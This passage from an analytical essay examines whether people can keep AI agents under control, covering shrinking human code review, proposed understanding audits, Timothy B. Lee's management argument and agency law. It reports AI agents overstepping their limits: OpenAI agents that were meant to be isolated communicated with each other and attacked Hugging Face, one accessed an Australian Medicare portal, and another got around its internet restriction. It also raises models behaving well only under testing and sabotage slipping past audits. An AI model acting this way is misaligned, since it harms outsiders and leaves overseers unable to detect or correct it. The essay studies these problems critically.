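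Output per developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level after ten months. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

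The percentages don't show how much the unreviewed work grew, so the table applies them to the company's total number of changes, scaled so that the early 2025 total is 100.

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers might have commented on more if the company had rewarded careful review as well as output.

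The code did not obviously get worse. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The AI may have done good work, and an automated reviewer may have caught errors that a tired human would have missed. But faults that nobody has noticed don't lead developers to undo changes. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain.

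They also regard their results as an upper bound on the effect of AI adoption elsewhere, because this company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it. The developers chose when to start using the tools, so the study cannot determine exactly how much of the extra output AI caused. The shift in reviewing is easier to establish because the company's records show it directly.

Reviewers increasingly rely on AI even when they look at a change themselves. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and a quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. Reassuringly, 89 per cent checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. The interviews suggest that the growing number of pull requests pushed people towards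 AI review, rather than AI review leading to more pull requests.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to check whether anyone still understands the work. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research or development and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, as in a thesis defense. Between them, they would have to understand its design, how the code behaves and how they reached their conclusions. If they could not, they would have to stop developing it and hold back any release that depended on it until they could. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

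Auditors would need to examine only a sample of a team's work. If the team fails to understand 30 per cent of its work, auditing five randomly chosen pieces has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one it doesn't understand. Random audits are much worse at finding a single sabotaged item. If only one of 100 pieces contains a hidden fault, five audits have a 5 per cent chance of picking it, and even then the team might explain the piece fluently without noticing the fault.

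The proposal assumes that people's approval is meaningless if they don't understand what they are approving. This is too strong for work whose results people can check directly, such as whether a program runs faster. It is more convincing for AI research, where a flaw can pass into a trained model, and the company may not detect it or may have to retrain the model to remove it.

### Two incidents and what OpenAI knew

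In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's August technical report and an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, describe much of the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
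| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Hugging Face told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably done it. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at half a minute each would take one person more than 14 working weeks. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

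The other incident took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, at least one month and possibly nearly three months later, and notified the Australian government in September. The government could not act on OpenAI's discovery until then.

In both cases the principal was weak mainly because it could not tell what its agents had done. OpenAI could still shut its agents down, but had no reason to until it discovered the attack. Such a delay matters more when agents work fast. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that nobody could control a version of him that ran a thousand times faster, and that this would be hard even if he wanted to be a good employee. At that speed, an agent could do about 19 years of work in the week between the end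 of the July attack and OpenAI's discovery of it.

Current agents are not always that fast, and OpenAI could stop the agents in both incidents. But both incidents involved outsiders who had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests or work, and who depended on how quickly OpenAI noticed the problem.

### The pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI could also enforce large decisions. In August it imposed a two-week pause on training aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

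On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25, the company had said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to the September 20 incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

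A few days later, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do.

These decisions are good evidence of real authority. The companies didn't need the agents' agreement, and they gave up time and probably revenue. They could do this because they controlled the computers the agents depended on, and because staff could still run the business while some of the agents were idle. The second condition becomes harder to meet as agents take over more of the work. A company whose engineers no longer understand its code may have to rely on the agents when it investigates them.

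The decisions also required somebody to notice a problem. Hugging Face revealed the attack in July, and OpenAI's own tests found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra. Those tests worked because the model overstepped its limits while people were watching. A model that recognised the tests might have behaved well in them, as Egorov and Sonin's brilliant vizier would, and OpenAI would have had no reason to hold it back.

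Competition did not prevent any of these pauses, but most of those of known length lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run. Anthropic's policy is more direct evidence that rivals affect decisions to pause. In February 2026, Semafor reported, the company dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor.

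Anthropic has responded by asking for limits that apply to everyone. Fortune described its June publication as a call for an industrywide pause, while The Next Web described a narrower proposal for a verifiable global mechanism that could slow or pause development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that they needed to. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

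A company that pauses bears most of the losses, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it. The pauses of 2026 followed embarrassing incidents, so pausing also helped the companies protect their reputations. A company would face a harder test if it had to pause long enough for a rival to overtake it, because of a danger the public had not yet seen.

### Timothy B. Lee's case for ordinary management

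The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks people can stay in charge of AI by using the methods they already use on each other. He made this argument in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI before the 2026 incidents. He was replying to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who feared that competition would force organisations to cut back on human checks. Lee argues that organisations need not give AI that much power in the first place.

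Lee concedes that approving every step does not work. When he tested Claude Code, it kept asking for permission to run commands he did not understand, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. But it could reach only the files in one directory, which limited the harm it could do. This is the principle of least privilege, under which a worker gets access only to what the job requires. Lee thinks it suits AI agents better than people, because a company can create a new copy for each task, confine it to a sandbox, and delete it if the result is poor.

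People would then review the result before using it. Software companies already keep old versions of their code, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer check each change, and release it to a few users first. Lee sees a similar pattern in other important decisions, where somebody writes a proposal and others criticise it before anyone carries it out. If an agent designs a factory in five minutes, the company can still take a month to review the plan, because construction will take much longer.

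Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers accept slow procedures because mistakes are so damaging to them. Lee doubts that competition would make them give up human review. He also thinks people will have something to contribute however clever the agents become. A chief executive who sees the factory plan may realise she forgot to mention a goal, or may know something from a private conversation that the agent could not have known.

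Readers of Understanding AI objected that a sufficiently capable agent could break out of its sandbox or persuade people to approve its plans, perhaps by producing good plans for a long time. They also argued that managers who constantly hear that a system is superhuman may defer to it, as people often defer to experts. Another reader pointed out that speed hardly matters in the example Lee chose. It does matter for a bodyguard, who can't wait for a committee to decide, especially if the attacker's AI doesn't wait for one.

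Lee replied that lawyers who filed unchecked AI work got into trouble, and the profession learned to check. He accepted that fighting was one of the harder cases, and expected armies to let machines make some tactical decisions, with bad consequences. But he thought generals would keep control of strategy, such as how many drones to send to each part of the battlefield. He thought much of the remaining disagreement came from people's different views on how far intelligence can make up for a lack of knowledge, relationships and physical resources.

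The events of 2026 count against some of Lee's expectations. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate communicated with each other and attacked another company. Lee had also predicted that programmers would have more time for careful review once agents did the routine work, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, a smaller share of the work got careful human review. That company sells customer-support software, though, so its experience is weak evidence about whether hospitals will keep reviewing what matters most to them.

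Other events fit his argument well. OpenAI made mistakes, suffered for them, and stopped work until it could improve its safeguards, which is the trial and error he predicted. His view is therefore quite plausible as long as people discover mistakes and can recover from them. It is weakest for AI research, because agents can write the proposal, check it and run the experiment without waiting for physical construction.

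### What agency law offers

Lee relies on the management of human workers, which the law supports. Kolt examines how far the common law of agency could help with AI agents, and some of that law's rules suit a weak principal very well.

A human agent's duty of disclosure requires her to make reasonable efforts to tell her principal any fact she knows the principal would want, including her own breaches of duty. If they later disagree about whether she disclosed enough, the burden of proof is on her, the party with the information. If an AI agent could have such a duty and had fulfilled it, OpenAI would have learned about the Medicare portal in June.

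The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit from the principal's business without consent, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use confidential information for anyone else's benefit. Under this duty, the principal does not have to list every trick in advance, which a weak principal could not do. Kolt considers a version for AI in which the law would presume an agent disloyal until it explained how its actions served the user. The user would still have to judge the explanation, and experiments on persuasion suggest that people find this difficult.

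Under agency law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. AI agents can create or call on other agents in moments, so a similar rule would help people keep track of which agents are working for them. Kolt asks whether a subagent should report to the AI agent that appointed it or directly to the human. Reporting directly to the human would provide information that the first agent did not control, as long as there were few enough reports to read.

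All of these duties require an agent that a court can hold to them. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law, treats computer programs "at present" as tools of the people who use them, so programs cannot be legal agents with duties of their own. Even if the law changed, a duty to disclose what an agent knows would require a way to establish what an AI system knows, and researchers have not solved that problem.

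The sanctions also depend on a human's fear of losing a job, licence or reputation. A company can delete the copy of an AI system that misbehaved, but this deters the other copies only if their training has made them care about deletion.

Recognising AI systems as legal agents might weaken control over them. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who notes that a principal is not liable when an agent exceeds its actual or apparent authority. A company could argue that it was not liable for an agent's worst behaviour because it had never authorised that behaviour. Treating the system as the company's tool avoids that argument and keeps attention on people who do respond to fines and bad publicity.

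Loyalty to the principal would not protect outsiders either. An agent devoted to its developer might break into another company if it thought the developer would benefit. Kolt therefore wants agents to consider interests beyond their users', and wants the law to divide liability among those who design, operate and use them. Liability cannot make an agent honest, but having to pay for the harm an agent does would give a company good reason to detect it sooner.
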